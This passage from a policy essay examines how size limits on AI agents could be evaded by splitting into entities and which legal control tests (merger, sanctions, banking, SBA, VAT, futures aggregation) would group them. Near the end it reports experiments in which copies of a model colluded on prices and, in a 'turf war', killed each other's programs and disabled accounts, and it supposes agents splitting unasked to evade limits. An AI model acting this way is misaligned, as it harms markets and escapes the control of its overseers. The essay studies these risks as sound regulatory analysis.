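Queues for computing time have a similar weakness. If a data centre runs the shortest jobs first, a user can wait less by cutting a long job into pieces. Moulin (2008), in *Proportional scheduling, split-proofness, and merge-proofness*, proves that users can game any fixed rule for ordering jobs by splitting their jobs, merging them, or both. A lottery avoids this by drawing the job to run last, with each job's chance proportional to its size, and then repeating the draw among the rest. But it only works for users who care about their average wait, and someone with a deadline may not.

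### Bidding under several names

Bidders can also gain from using extra names in a market with no size limit. Economists call an auction false-name-proof if no bidder can do better than by bidding honestly under one name. In *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) examine whether auctions that sell several goods at once can have this property. They start from the textbook design, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, which gives the goods to whoever values them most and charges each winner for the loss its presence causes the other bidders. Honest bidding is always the best strategy in this auction when every bidder has only one name.

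In a version of their example with two building plots, one bidder values each plot at $7 million, and a rival would pay $12 million for both but nothing for just one. Bidding under one name, the first bidder wins both plots and pays $12 million, the value the rival loses by not getting them. Under two names, each asking for one plot, the bidder still wins both but pays $10 million in total, a saving of $2 million. Each name pays only $5 million because, without it, the other bidders would have got $12 million of value instead of $7 million.

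No auction design fixes this in general. Yokoo and colleagues prove, by working through one case, that a false-name-proof auction of several goods cannot always give the goods to the bidders who value them most.

1. Ann values the first plot at $10 million, Bob values the second at $10 million, and a developer values the pair at $11 million. Ann and Bob should win.
2. Neither can owe much more than $1 million. If Ann valued her plot at only slightly over $1 million, she should still win, and she would refuse to pay more than that. The real Ann could get the same price by bidding the same amount.
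3. Now suppose Bob stays away and Ann values both plots at $10 million each. She has to be able to buy the pair for about $2 million, since otherwise she would bid under two names.
4. Carol, who values the plots at $5 million each, should lose to the developer. But she can copy Ann's bid and buy both for about $2 million, so honest bidding is no longer her best choice.

The textbook auction is false-name-proof if the goods are identical and each extra one is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. False names become a risk when a bidder wants a package of goods, as the developer does. An authority selling agents permits to hold assets could sell only interchangeable permits, but their value might still jump once a bidder had enough for a whole warehouse.

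In *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, Nag (2025) studies a market where participants trade bundles of goods at prices calculated from everyone's reports. The market's designers had shown that no single identity gains much by lying when the market is large. Nag asks what happens when one principal controls many identities. The guarantee carries over to principals only if the largest principal's share of all identities shrinks towards zero as the market grows. A principal who keeps a steady share can go on gaining, as long as pushing prices in some direction is profitable. A market with a million participants is therefore not very competitive if one principal controls 300,000 of them.

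Nag also calculates that, in a market with *n* identities, running *k* of them should cost at least roughly *k*(*A*/√*n* + *B*/*n*), where *A* and *B* depend on the market. The necessary cost per identity therefore falls as the market grows. Between 10,000 identities and a million, the first term shrinks by about nine tenths. This is encouraging for large exchanges, but the calculation assumes that prices respond smoothly to changes in demand, and it covers only gains from moving prices. It doesn't cover what a trader gains by splitting under a size limit, where each identity brings its own legal allowance.

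### Equal allowances and copied heads

A limit of $10 million per agent gives every agent the same allowance. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that equal allowances fail when recipients can copy themselves, because each copy gets its own allowance. They discuss digital minds that might deserve moral consideration, but the same problem arises with software that doesn't.

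Suppose a government spends $12 billion a year on a basic income for a million people, so each gets $12,000. If nine million digital minds also qualify, each recipient gets $1,200, and the digital minds receive 90 percent of the money. An amount that is comfortable for a digital mind could be far too little for a human to live on. Giving each digital mind an equal vote creates the same problem, because whoever can afford the most copies wins the election.

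In their work on claims problems, Ju and colleagues show that under equal division, a fixed group of claimants cannot gain by shifting claims among themselves. The rule fails when someone can add a claimant who brings nothing and still receives a share, as an empty shell entity with its own $10 million allowance does.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what rules people would accept if humans could duplicate themselves at will. They think parents might have to post a bond to cover a child's needs or obtain one of a limited number of permits, and a person who made duplicates might have to share one vote with them. The equivalent for a size limit is that all the copies share their creator's $10 million limit. This is aggregation, and it removes the gain from copying without restricting the number of copies. A bond, like minimum capital, would do little to deter a rich owner.

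### Comparing the units

A limit can apply to each legal entity, human owner, instance or model. The quantity it caps can be computing power, assets or market activity. An owner can't duplicate these quantities, but can spread them out or disguise them.

| Unit | How cheaply an owner can multiply or spread it | Who a limit could wrongly catch |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Registration and upkeep, often a few thousand dollars a year | A joint venture whose many owners each have a small stake |
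| Human owner | A nominee's fee, plus the risk of theft or testimony | Someone with two businesses that separate agents run independently |
| Running instance | A little computing time | One instance that handles money for many unrelated clients |
| Model | Cheap if a small change to the weights makes a "new" model, very expensive if only fresh training does | Everyone who rents a popular model |
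| Computing power | Rented from several suppliers under several names | A weather service or film studio with heavy but harmless computing |
| Assets | Spread among companies, leased or borrowed | A custodian that holds property for other people |
| Market activity | Divided among accounts or days | A dealer that trades constantly but owns little |

Counting by instance is the worst choice because copies are so cheap. Legal entities are easier to count because a registry lists them, but they are nearly as easy to multiply. Counting by model would catch the dentist and miss an owner who used several vendors. (Whether copies of one model should ever count as one agent is a separate question, and it depends on how they behave.)

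Human owners are the hardest unit to multiply. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a blockchain-based economy in which a chain of ownership ties every agent to a human, who receives the agent's rewards and bears its penalties. If copies inherit the original's owner, a limit on each owner also covers an agent that splits without being asked, because nobody has to prove intent. But the named human may be a nominee, and a company with thousands of shareholders may have no owner who decides anything. A memberless company of the kind Bayern describes has no human owner.

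This suggests attaching the allowance to people rather than to agents. Each identified person could direct agents holding up to $10 million in total, and a company that could name no such person would get no allowance. The warehouse owner would then gain no extra allowance by forming an eleventh company, and could get more only by paying someone to pose as the person directing its agents. The rule would still combine the holdings of a person's two businesses even if they really were independent, so it would need some way for that person to show their independence.

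What the limit should count depends on the harm lawmakers want to prevent. If they fear concentrated ownership, it should count assets, including property the agent leases or otherwise controls. Otherwise an agent that owns warehouses could get under the limit by selling them to an investor and renting them back. If lawmakers fear that agents will move prices, market activity is a better measure. Computing power is a poor measure of wealth, but it is a useful check on the other figures because every copy of an agent uses some, whatever name is on the account.

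### What AI laws count now

Existing AI laws don't limit the size of agents, but some impose duties based on size. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, counts the computation used to train a model. Above 10^25 operations (basic arithmetic steps such as multiplications), the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks, among other duties. The provider can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, so staying just under it doesn't guarantee that a developer will avoid these duties.

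A training threshold is somewhat hard to evade by splitting, because ten models each trained with a tenth of the computation don't add up to one large model. But it doesn't limit how many copies run after training, so a million copies of a model just below the threshold could run without crossing it.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets thresholds for both computation and revenue. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the computation used for later modifications. The heaviest duties apply only if the developer "together with its affiliates" had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates are, broadly, companies under common control. If a developer and its sister company each earn $300 million, their combined revenue of $600 million exceeds the threshold. A company therefore can't avoid the revenue threshold by moving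 its sales to a subsidiary, but the computation threshold still applies to each model separately.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules should apply mainly according to who the developer is. Their sample rule covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced, general-purpose AI. One reason they give is that training computation is a poor guide to what a model can do. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding because it spent longer working on each question. It almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047, the vetoed California bill that preceded SB 53.

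Training computation is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a failed training run, the computation used to generate training data, or the learning that a model does after release. Every unclear case gives a developer another way to stay just under the limit. They add that hundreds of small models working in parallel may be no safer than one large model. Some dangers, such as an employee sabotaging the developer's safety systems, don't come from a model's features. But a law triggered by dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for them.

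They consider two objections. The first is that a developer could spread its research spending among several companies to keep each below $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to see through such arrangements, and that an attempt would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier (five to ten in the United States). The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers who spend far less. They concede that this could happen and that they have no very good answer for regulating everyone behind the frontier.

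The reply about splitting is convincing for companies that spend a billion dollars a year on research, but it doesn't carry over to a limit on agents. Perhaps millions of people could, like the warehouse owner, rent a model and set up ten companies without anyone noticing. The owner also spends nothing on AI research, so a trigger based on research spending would miss the whole business. The choice to regulate whoever runs the operation, instead of the software it uses, does carry over. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow that the target may sometimes be "closely related groups of entities", and a limit on agents would depend on that exception in almost every case that mattered. Its drafters would have to define how closely related the entities must be.

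## Tests of common control in existing law

Several fields of law already have tests for how closely related companies must be before a regulator counts them as one. These range from counting shares to weighing every tie between two businesses. A new version of the warehouse business shows how much the choice of test matters. The owner now holds only 30 percent of each of the ten companies. A different passive investor holds the other 70 percent of each company, and these investors have never met. By contract, the owner's agent decides what each company buys. Each still has $9 million, and the limit is still $10 million.

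### Owning half of a company

The most mechanical test comes from US merger control. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the government before large mergers. This duty can depend on the size of the buyer and the seller, so the rules specify which companies belong to each side. A holder controls a corporation if it has at least 50 percent of the voting shares, or a present contractual power to appoint at least half of the directors. For an LLC or a partnership, the test is a right to at least half of the profits, or to at least half of the assets if the business dissolves. The parties trace control up to an "ultimate parent entity" that nobody else controls, and that parent and everything it controls count as a single buyer or seller.

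Companies have to apply this test themselves before they close a deal, which is usually practical because they need only a share register and a few contracts. But under this test, each passive investor controls one warehouse because it holds 70 percent, while the owner, with 30 percent of each, controls none. The result is strange because the warehouses are treated as having ten unrelated parents, even though none of those investors makes any decisions.

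US sanctions law also uses a 50 percent threshold, but adds up the stakes of different owners. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and organisations ("blocked persons") whose property Americans must freeze. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), the freeze extends to any company in which blocked persons together own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, so two blocked persons with 25 percent each are enough. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* explains that if blocked persons own less than 50 percent of a company, their stake is ignored when calculating their indirect ownership of other companies through it. Control without ownership doesn't normally trigger the freeze, although OFAC advises caution in such cases and may add the company to the list.

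In September 2025, the Commerce Department copied this test into its export controls. Its Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive many American goods. Until then, the restrictions did not cover a legally distinct subsidiary unless the Bureau listed it too, so a listed company could form a new subsidiary each time the Bureau listed the last one. The Bureau gave this evasion as a main reason for the new rule, published in the Federal Register as *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). The rule automatically restricts any foreign company that is at least 50 percent owned by listed entities, "individually or in the aggregate".

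In the rule's own example, one listed company owns 35 percent of a third company and another listed company owns 15 percent. Their stakes total 50 percent, so the restrictions cover the third company. They also cover a fourth company if the third owns half of it, even though the listed companies' combined share of the fourth company's profits is only 25 percent. One more such link reduces that share to 12.5 percent. Yet the rule does not cover a company in which one listed company directly owns 49 percent and no other listed company has a stake. The Bureau tries to cover such cases by treating a large minority stake or an overlapping board as a warning sign that exporters must look into. An exporter who cannot work out the ownership percentage must resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or find an exception. Exporters are liable for mistakes even if they acted in good faith.

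The rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, in exchange for China suspending its export controls on rare earths, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). In November 2026, the Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. The suspension was a concession in a trade dispute, so it is weak evidence of whether the test works.

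OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report cited in the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of companies with likely ties to the Chinese military, but that list restricts military purchasing, not the sale of AI services to subsidiaries. The Atlantic Council proposes expanding the affiliates rule. It also proposes tracking key people, because the founders and staff of spyware companies routinely reappear under new company names.

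A rule against splitting could borrow this method of adding together the stakes held by members of a group. If five warehouse companies in one group each took 10 percent of another company, their combined 50 percent would bring it into the group. But a 50 percent threshold is too high to cover the owner in the example, who holds 30 percent stakes alongside unconnected investors.

### Influence with fewer shares

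The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 regulates companies that control banks, partly to keep banking separate from other business. A company controls a bank if it holds at least 25 percent of any class of the bank's voting shares. A company also controls a bank if it controls the election of most of the directors, or if the Federal Reserve finds, after a chance for a hearing, that it exercises a "controlling influence" over the bank's management or policies.

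For decades, investors had to infer the meaning of that phrase from the Federal Reserve's past decisions and the advice of its staff. In 2020 the Federal Reserve issued a rule with presumptions that an investor can try to rebut. These presumptions become stricter as the investor's share of the votes rises. The table shows the presumptions about business dealings between the investor and the company.

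| Investor's share of the votes | Dealings that create a presumption of control |
|---|---|
| 5% to under 10% | 10% or more of the company's yearly revenue or expenses |
| 10% to under 15% | 5% or more |
| 15% to under 25% | 2% or more |

An investor with at least 5 percent of the votes is also presumed to have control if its representatives fill a quarter of the board. At 15 percent, sharing one senior manager with the company is enough. The reasoning is that a modest stake gives more power to an investor that has other ways to put pressure on the company.

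Under this test, the warehouse owner's 30 percent stakes would be enough to establish control. Suppose the owner cut them to 12 percent and had a management company rent the agent to each warehouse company for $24,000 a year. If a warehouse company's yearly expenses were $400,000, the fee would be 6 percent of them, above the 5 percent threshold for a 12 percent stake. The same fee would fall below the higher threshold for an 8 percent stake.

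The owner would still face another presumption, which applies at any share of the votes. The Federal Reserve presumes control if one company has an agreement to direct another's general management or core business decisions, or to exercise significant influence over them. The contracts that put the owner's agent in charge of purchases would probably trigger this presumption even if the owner sold every share, which makes it more useful for agent-run companies than any percentage threshold.

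The presumption would need two changes, however. First, it would have to cover individuals. The Act regulates only companies and leaves individuals to a separate banking statute, so a person who signed the contracts in their own name would fall outside it. Second, it would have to distinguish controlling an agent from supplying its model. A company that rents out a popular AI model has an agreement with every customer, and its software may make core decisions for all of them, so a literal reading could make the vendor the controller of thousands of unrelated businesses. A drafter could avoid this by basing control on who sets the agent's goals and can change its instructions.

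### Power and dependence

The US government reserves some contracts for small businesses. To decide whether a firm is small, the Small Business Administration (SBA) adds the receipts or employees of the firm's affiliates to its own. Two firms are affiliates if one has the power to control the other, or if a third party has the power to control both. Unused power counts too, because a firm that could call on a large owner doesn't need the help meant for small ones. So does negative power, such as a minority shareholder's ability to block ordinary decisions. The SBA considers ownership, management, earlier ties and contracts, and it can find affiliation from all the circumstances together even if no single fact would suffice.

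One ground for finding affiliation is economic dependence. The SBA may presume it if a firm earned 70 percent or more of its receipts from another firm over the previous three fiscal years, because such a firm would find it hard to refuse its main customer's demands. The firm can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that it is new and has only had time to win a few contracts. Close relatives' firms also count as affiliates if they do business with each other or share resources, unless they can show a "clear line of fracture".

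For the warehouses, the general test works better than the 70 percent dependence test. The passive investors have power through their shares and the owner through the management contracts. The SBA's wording allows more than one party to have control, so the general test could probably be used to group all ten companies under the owner. The dependence test would miss them because their money comes from many tenants. A warehouse company that pays $24,000 a year for its agent may be unable to function for a day without it, but that dependence doesn't appear in its receipts. A dependence test for agents would have to be based on whether the company could replace its agent, with its files and passwords, without the owner's consent.

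The SBA may also find a new firm affiliated with an existing one if the existing firm's officers, major owners or key employees set up and run the new firm in a related industry, and the existing firm supplies it with contracts, money or technical help. An agent that opens a second company and puts a copy of itself in charge creates a very similar arrangement. But the rule's wording would need to change to cover agents, because an agent is not an officer, an owner or an employee.

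### Links in practice

A British business must register for VAT once its taxable sales over twelve months exceed £90,000, which gives small businesses a reason to split, as Japan's threshold did. A couple who run a pub might put the bar in one spouse's name and the kitchen in the other's. The Value Added Tax Act 1994 lets the tax authority issue a direction that treats the separate parts as one taxable person. To decide whether a separation is artificial, officials consider how closely "financial, economic and organisational links" bind the parts, rather than applying a percentage test.

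Official guidance gives examples of each kind of link. Parts have financial links if, for example, one supports another that could not survive alone, or they share an interest in the proceeds. They have economic links if they pursue the same objective or serve the same customers. Organisational links include common managers, employees, premises or equipment. The test is this open because a family can arrange share ownership however it likes, but would find it harder to run a pub's kitchen as a separate business from the bar.

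The ten warehouse companies have strong organisational links because one agent manages all of them. If the owner also lends them money and they send tenants to each other, they have the other two kinds of link as well. Officials would not need to prove who owned what. But the test gives an honest owner little certainty, because the statute does not say how many links are too many. Two businesses that only share a bookkeeping agent have an organisational link of a sort. An appeal offers limited help, since the tribunal can overturn a direction only if the authority could not reasonably have been satisfied that its conditions were met.

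The combined business has to register only from the date of the direction or a later date stated in it, so the owners keep whatever they saved before then. If a limit on agents worked this way and carried no other penalty, the original warehouse owner, who gained up to $4.455 million a year from splitting, could split for three years and keep more than $13 million.

The first qualification is that officials don't need a direction if they find that the parts were never separate businesses and the second name was only a label. They can then claim tax from the date when the single business should have registered. The second is that officials can add a newcomer to an existing direction, with effect from the newcomer's first taxable sales or the start of the original direction, whichever is later. This second power would suit software well, because an agent can open another company quickly, but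 officials could still add it to the group from its first taxable sale.

### Position limits in futures markets

The closest existing model for a size limit on agents is probably the US rule on futures trading. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as wheat, at a set price on a later date. Someone who holds enough of them can move the price, so the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how many contracts one speculator may hold in certain commodities. Its aggregation rule, 17 CFR 150.4, determines whose contracts count together. CME Group's *Position Limits* shows that exchanges use the same basic test for their own limits.

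Under the CFTC's aggregation rule, a person must add up all positions in accounts where that person "directly or indirectly" controls trading or has an ownership interest of 10 percent or more. The rule also combines the positions of people who trade under an express or implied agreement. The CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016), which set out the present version, gives two reasons for counting ownership as well as control. Ownership is usually clear, whereas a test of control alone would force officials to investigate who directed the trading in every case. An owner might also use a stake to influence trading indirectly. The CFTC took the 10 percent threshold from its predecessor's practice and formally adopted it in 1979. The agency has generally found that smaller stakes raise no concern about indirect influence when somebody else makes the trading decisions.

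An owner above the ownership threshold normally counts a company's whole position, not a proportional share. The CFTC considered proportional counting but rejected it as too hard to administer, because stakes keep changing. It also observed that a significant owner may be able to influence all of a company's trading decisions. If the owner in the warehouse example had only three companies, proportional counting would assign it 30 percent of their $27 million, or $8.1 million, which is under the limit even though one agent directed the full amount.

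Such a low threshold would catch many companies that are independent in practice. The rule therefore lets an owner leave out the positions of a company, even a wholly owned one, when five conditions hold.

1. Neither side knows the other's trading decisions.
2. They trade using "separately developed and independent trading systems".
3. They have and enforce written procedures that keep each from getting data about the other's trades, including separate physical locations.
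4. They share no employees who control trading decisions.
5. No risk management system shares one side's trades or strategy with employees who control the other's trading.

The owner must file a notice that describes the circumstances and includes a senior officer's statement that the conditions are met. The notice takes effect on filing, but the CFTC can demand proof afterwards. An owner has 60 days to file after buying a stake. An owner who was eligible and forgot to file has a short grace period, but one who wrongly believed it was eligible gets no relief.

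A limit that gives each person one allowance could use this combination to exempt someone's independent businesses. The regulator would only have to show that ownership exceeds a low threshold, and the owner, who has the evidence, would then have to show that the businesses are independent. The exemption also reduces a side effect of aggregation. The CFTC worried that combining too many companies would force corporate groups to monitor and coordinate trading across subsidiaries that had previously operated separately. A limit on agents could likewise make independent agents report their holdings to one another to stay under a shared total.

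Groups that don't qualify can still comply by dividing the limit among themselves. In the CFTC's example, a parent company caps each of three subsidiaries at 30 percent of the legal limit, which leaves a 10 percent cushion. The warehouse owner could likewise keep ten companies by capping each at $900,000.

### Two funds running the same model

Suppose that two funds, North and South, each run an instance of the same rented AI model. North holds 700 wheat contracts, South holds 600, and the limit is 1,000 (an invented figure). If the funds have no common owner or controller and no agreement with each other, they don't have to prove that they are independent. The rule doesn't combine traders' positions merely because they use the same software.

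One clause requires aggregation of positions in accounts or pools with "substantially identical trading strategies", whatever the size of the stake, but it applies only to positions that belong to the same person. Suppose an investor owned 8 percent of each of twenty funds, all with the same strategy and 700 contracts each. None of the stakes would reach 10 percent, but the investor's share would be 56 contracts per fund, or 1,120 in total, which is over the limit. The clause exists to stop people from building a large position in this way. When the industry objected that someone with $10,000 in each of two billion-dollar index funds would have to count both entire funds, the CFTC replied that the person would count only the $20,000.

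The clause has had little practical effect. In 2017, CFTC staff first issued a letter relaxing parts of the aggregation rule. CFTC (2022) described an extension that included limits on the strategies clause. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Extends No Action Relief on Certain Position Aggregation Requirements* reports that three industry associations asked for the further extension in 2025. Under that relief, traders need not aggregate positions for identical strategies unless they are wilfully circumventing the limits, according to Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025). Under the rule's text, only the strategies matter, but in practice the staff also look for intent. There is therefore little experience of deciding how similar two strategies must be, and none of it would transfer easily to AI agents.

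Now suppose North owns 15 percent of South. Unless North meets the five conditions, it must add South's 600 contracts to its own 700, which puts it over the limit.

The condition about trading systems is the hardest to apply, and whether funds meet it depends on what the model does. The CFTC defines a trading system as "a process or method for deciding on the timing and direction of trades", and distinguishes it from an order execution platform, which carries out decisions it receives. If human managers at each fund choose the trades and the model only places the orders, the funds can share the model, provided that neither can see the other's orders. If the model decides when to buy, it is part of the trading system.

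That doesn't automatically disqualify the funds. The CFTC accepts that two firms may use the same off-the-shelf software, or even customised or in-house software, as long as they could not use it to coordinate indirectly. Its concern is traders who know that others use the same system with the same settings. For an AI agent, the settings would include its instructions, the data it receives and any extra training. North would therefore want records of who wrote each fund's instructions and when, and evidence that neither fund had seen the other's. If both used the vendor's standard trading instructions, each would know the other's settings, and the claim of separate development would be weak.

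The outcome is less clear if the two models make the same trades without any coordination. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy warned in a 2014 comment that firms with a common owner could in effect coordinate by using the same third-party algorithm, whether or not they intended to. The CFTC's explanation supports two answers. The agency says the condition is meant to prevent the use of a trading system to coordinate, which suggests that accidental similarity is harmless. But it also expresses concern that systems that weren't developed separately could apply similar strategies "even without the sharing of trading information". On the second reading, shared weights alone could be a problem if most of the strategy came from them rather than from the instructions.

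Today, two funds with substantial instructions of their own would probably pass, because the model looks like any other purchased software, but two funds whose instructions amounted to "trade wheat profitably" probably should not pass. North could support its case by running both systems on the same past prices and comparing the timing and direction of their trades, but the rule doesn't require such a test. Another commenter, Occupy the SEC, argued that firms with a collusive strategy would be reluctant to report it, and that exchanges should search trading data for correlations. The CFTC instead kept a system that relies on the owner's statement, with proof on request. Relying on that statement is a weakness if the senior officer doesn't understand how the software it covers behaves.

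Some of the other conditions are easier to apply to AI agents than others. To show that neither side knows the other's decisions, the instances would need separate memories and logs. The CFTC generally allows a firm to see an affiliate's positions at the end of the day if it can't use them to "infer trading strategies". A capable model may be able to infer a strategy from figures that a clerk could not interpret, so this condition becomes stricter as models improve.

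Traders in the same building can generally count as being in separate physical locations if locked doors restrict access between them. Giving supposedly independent traders their own desks is not enough. For AI agents, the equivalent of a locked door might be separate accounts, passwords and storage for each instance. Two sessions under one login would probably not be separate enough, since they are more like two desks in the same room.

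An AI instance is not an employee, so one agent could trade for both funds without violating the literal wording of the ban on shared employees, although it would fail the condition about knowledge. A human who writes instructions for both funds' agents might well count as a shared employee. South would not become independent by having its own manager routinely approve suggestions from North's agent. Under the CFTC's 1979 policy, regularly following another person's suggestions is evidence that the other person controls the account.

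A shared risk management agent could be acceptable. The rule lets risk staff see both funds' positions in real time, and reduce them under procedures fixed in advance, if they don't pass the information to anyone who makes trading decisions. For AI agents, this would require proof that the risk agent and the trading agents could not read the same memory.

The warehouse owner could not make that argument. One agent chooses every company's purchases, so there is control as well as ownership. Separate instructions or passwords would not change who directs the agent.

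### When no person is at the top

These tests identify controllers in different ways, but they all assume that a controller is a human or a legal entity. The newest US chip rule, which took effect in November 2026, makes the same assumption. It restricts the use of advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with an "ultimate parent company" headquartered in China, among other places, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

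The table shows how the tests apply to the owner with 30 percent stakes and to ten of Bayern's memberless companies, all run by one agent.

| Test | Owner with 30% of each company | Ten memberless companies with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Merger notification | Ten separate parents | Ten separate parents |
| Sanctions and export controls | Not joined | Not joined |
| Bank holding companies | Joined, if the owner acts through a company | Not joined, unless a company directs the agent |
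| Small Business Administration | Probably joined | Uncertain |
| UK VAT | Probably joined | Possibly joined |
| Futures position limits | Joined | Uncertain |

The British test does best in the last column because it relies on links between companies and doesn't require an owner above them. Tax officials could name all ten companies in a direction and make them jointly liable for the tax. The results under the SBA and futures tests are uncertain because the agent controls every company but is not legally a "party" or a "person". Under those tests, officials could try to show an identity of interest or an implied agreement among the companies, although "agreement" would be an odd description when one agent controls them all.

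Two LLCs that own each other have no ultimate parent under the merger rules. The SBA's wording covers this pair because it treats firms as affiliates when one controls the other. A drafter can therefore close this loophole by grouping companies by their control of one another, without looking for a parent, but the group would still have no human who could sign the CFTC's notice or be held responsible for a false one.

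If an agent splits without being asked, tests based on its principal's power work better than tests based on the principal's conduct. A principal who can read the agent's files and shut it down has the power to control all of its companies, even if the principal never uses that power. The futures rule holds an owner responsible for a company's practices only to the extent that the owner "is aware or should be aware" of them. The CFTC applies that phrase to anyone who can in effect control the company or who routinely has access to relevant information about it. Under that standard, a principal who had access to the agent's logs but never opened them could hardly avoid responsibility for nine companies the principal didn't know about.

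## Whether copies of one model count as one agent

The ten memberless companies are hard to group because officials have to find somebody in charge of them, and there may be no such person. A regulator could avoid that search by counting all instances running the same weights as one agent and applying the limit to their combined holdings.

### The case for counting by weights

Weights are a file, so an inspector who has two sets of them can tell within minutes whether they are identical. When a company rents its model, the vendor's billing records show which one it used. Neither check depends on anyone's intentions, so the rule would work against an agent that split itself without being asked. The checks also don't depend on share ownership, which a lawyer can rearrange in an afternoon, so the rule would work against two LLCs that own each other.

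A deeper reason to count copies as one agent is that they decide alike. Lawmakers might limit size so that too much property doesn't depend on one agent's judgment. If ten copies would all make the same decision in the same circumstances, dividing the warehouses among them hardly reduces how much property depends on that judgment.

Copies of one model do behave alike, sometimes to a surprising degree. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments on groups of its Claude agents. In one, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time to build a computer game. Each could name its own branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each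 agent in another group to build something impressive, more than half wrote one of two kinds of program, although they could have talked to each other to pick different projects.

The 30 agents had the same task and starting moment as well as the same weights, so the figure of 18 doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more because they will have different histories, but still to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

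Copies also make the same mistakes. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026), language models had to infer a hidden fact about a teammate, such as which conventions the teammate followed in a card game. The table shows how often one copy misread a teammate, and how often three copies all misread the same teammate.

| Model | One copy wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if errors were independent |
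|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% |

If errors were independent, the chance that *n* observers were all wrong would be the single error rate raised to the power *n*. Claude Opus 5.5 had a single error rate of 0.11, and all three copies were wrong at a rate of about 0.09, which is 0.11 raised to the power 1.1. Three copies therefore gave roughly the protection of 1.1 independent observers, compared with about 1.6 for the weaker model. Claude Opus 5.5 made fewer mistakes, but its copies shared nearly all of them. Some of this overlap comes from hard cases that would mislead anyone, and Beaumaster and Schrater found a milder version of the same pattern in people.

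### Unrelated customers and altered copies

Suppose 2 million small businesses rent the same model, and each lets its agent manage $50,000. Together the agents manage $100 billion, ten thousand times the limit. If the rule counted all copies with the same weights as one agent, a business that joined them would break the law on its first day because of property that strangers own, and it would have no way to learn the total or reduce it. The vendor could bring the total down to $10 million only by turning away all but 200 of its customers.

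Supplying the model doesn't by itself make the vendor their controller, although using an update to steer all 2 million customers' purchases would.

The rule would also miss many of the owners it was written for. An owner can fine-tune a model, or briefly train it further on chosen examples, which changes its numbers but can leave most of its behaviour intact. Distillation trains a second model to imitate the first one's answers, and the two may have no numbers in common. An owner can also avoid training altogether by running the same instruction files on different vendors' models. A company can also divide its work among several models, using one to choose buildings and another to negotiate the price, which leaves no single model to compare.

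Lawmakers could extend the rule to modified versions, but it would then cover everyone who had fine-tuned the same public model, which might include thousands of unrelated businesses. Technical matching could estimate how closely two models are related, but it can't show who controls them.

Shared weights are still some evidence of common control, and how strong that evidence is depends mostly on how rare the weights are. Suppose a share *s* of businesses use a particular model. If two unrelated businesses choose independently, the chance that both use it is *s*². If two businesses under common control use the same model nine times out of ten, the chance that both use this one is about 0.9*s*. A match therefore multiplies the odds of common control by about 0.9/*s*. The table starts from a 1 in 10,000 chance that two companies are under common control.

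| Share of businesses using the model | A match multiplies the odds by | Chance of common control after a match |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.25 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9,000 | 47% |

A match on a popular model is almost no evidence of common control. Two companies running the same privately fine-tuned model deserve a closer look, though even that match could have an innocent explanation. If a supplier sells one specialised model to every warehouse business in a state, the inspector has to measure *s* among warehouse businesses, where it may be close to one.

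### When copies cooperate and when they fight

Anthropic also tested how copies treat each other when each has its own interests. In one set of experiments, three to eight agents competed as sellers in a Bertrand game, an economic model in which rivals with the same costs should undercut one another until the price falls to cost. Anthropic gave all the agents the same wholesale price and had each maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

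In another experiment, Anthropic gave three instances of one model the incompatible jobs of rewriting the same Python program in different languages. None knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, they fought what Anthropic calls a turf war. With every model tested, the instances soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the others' programs, and some disabled the others' accounts.

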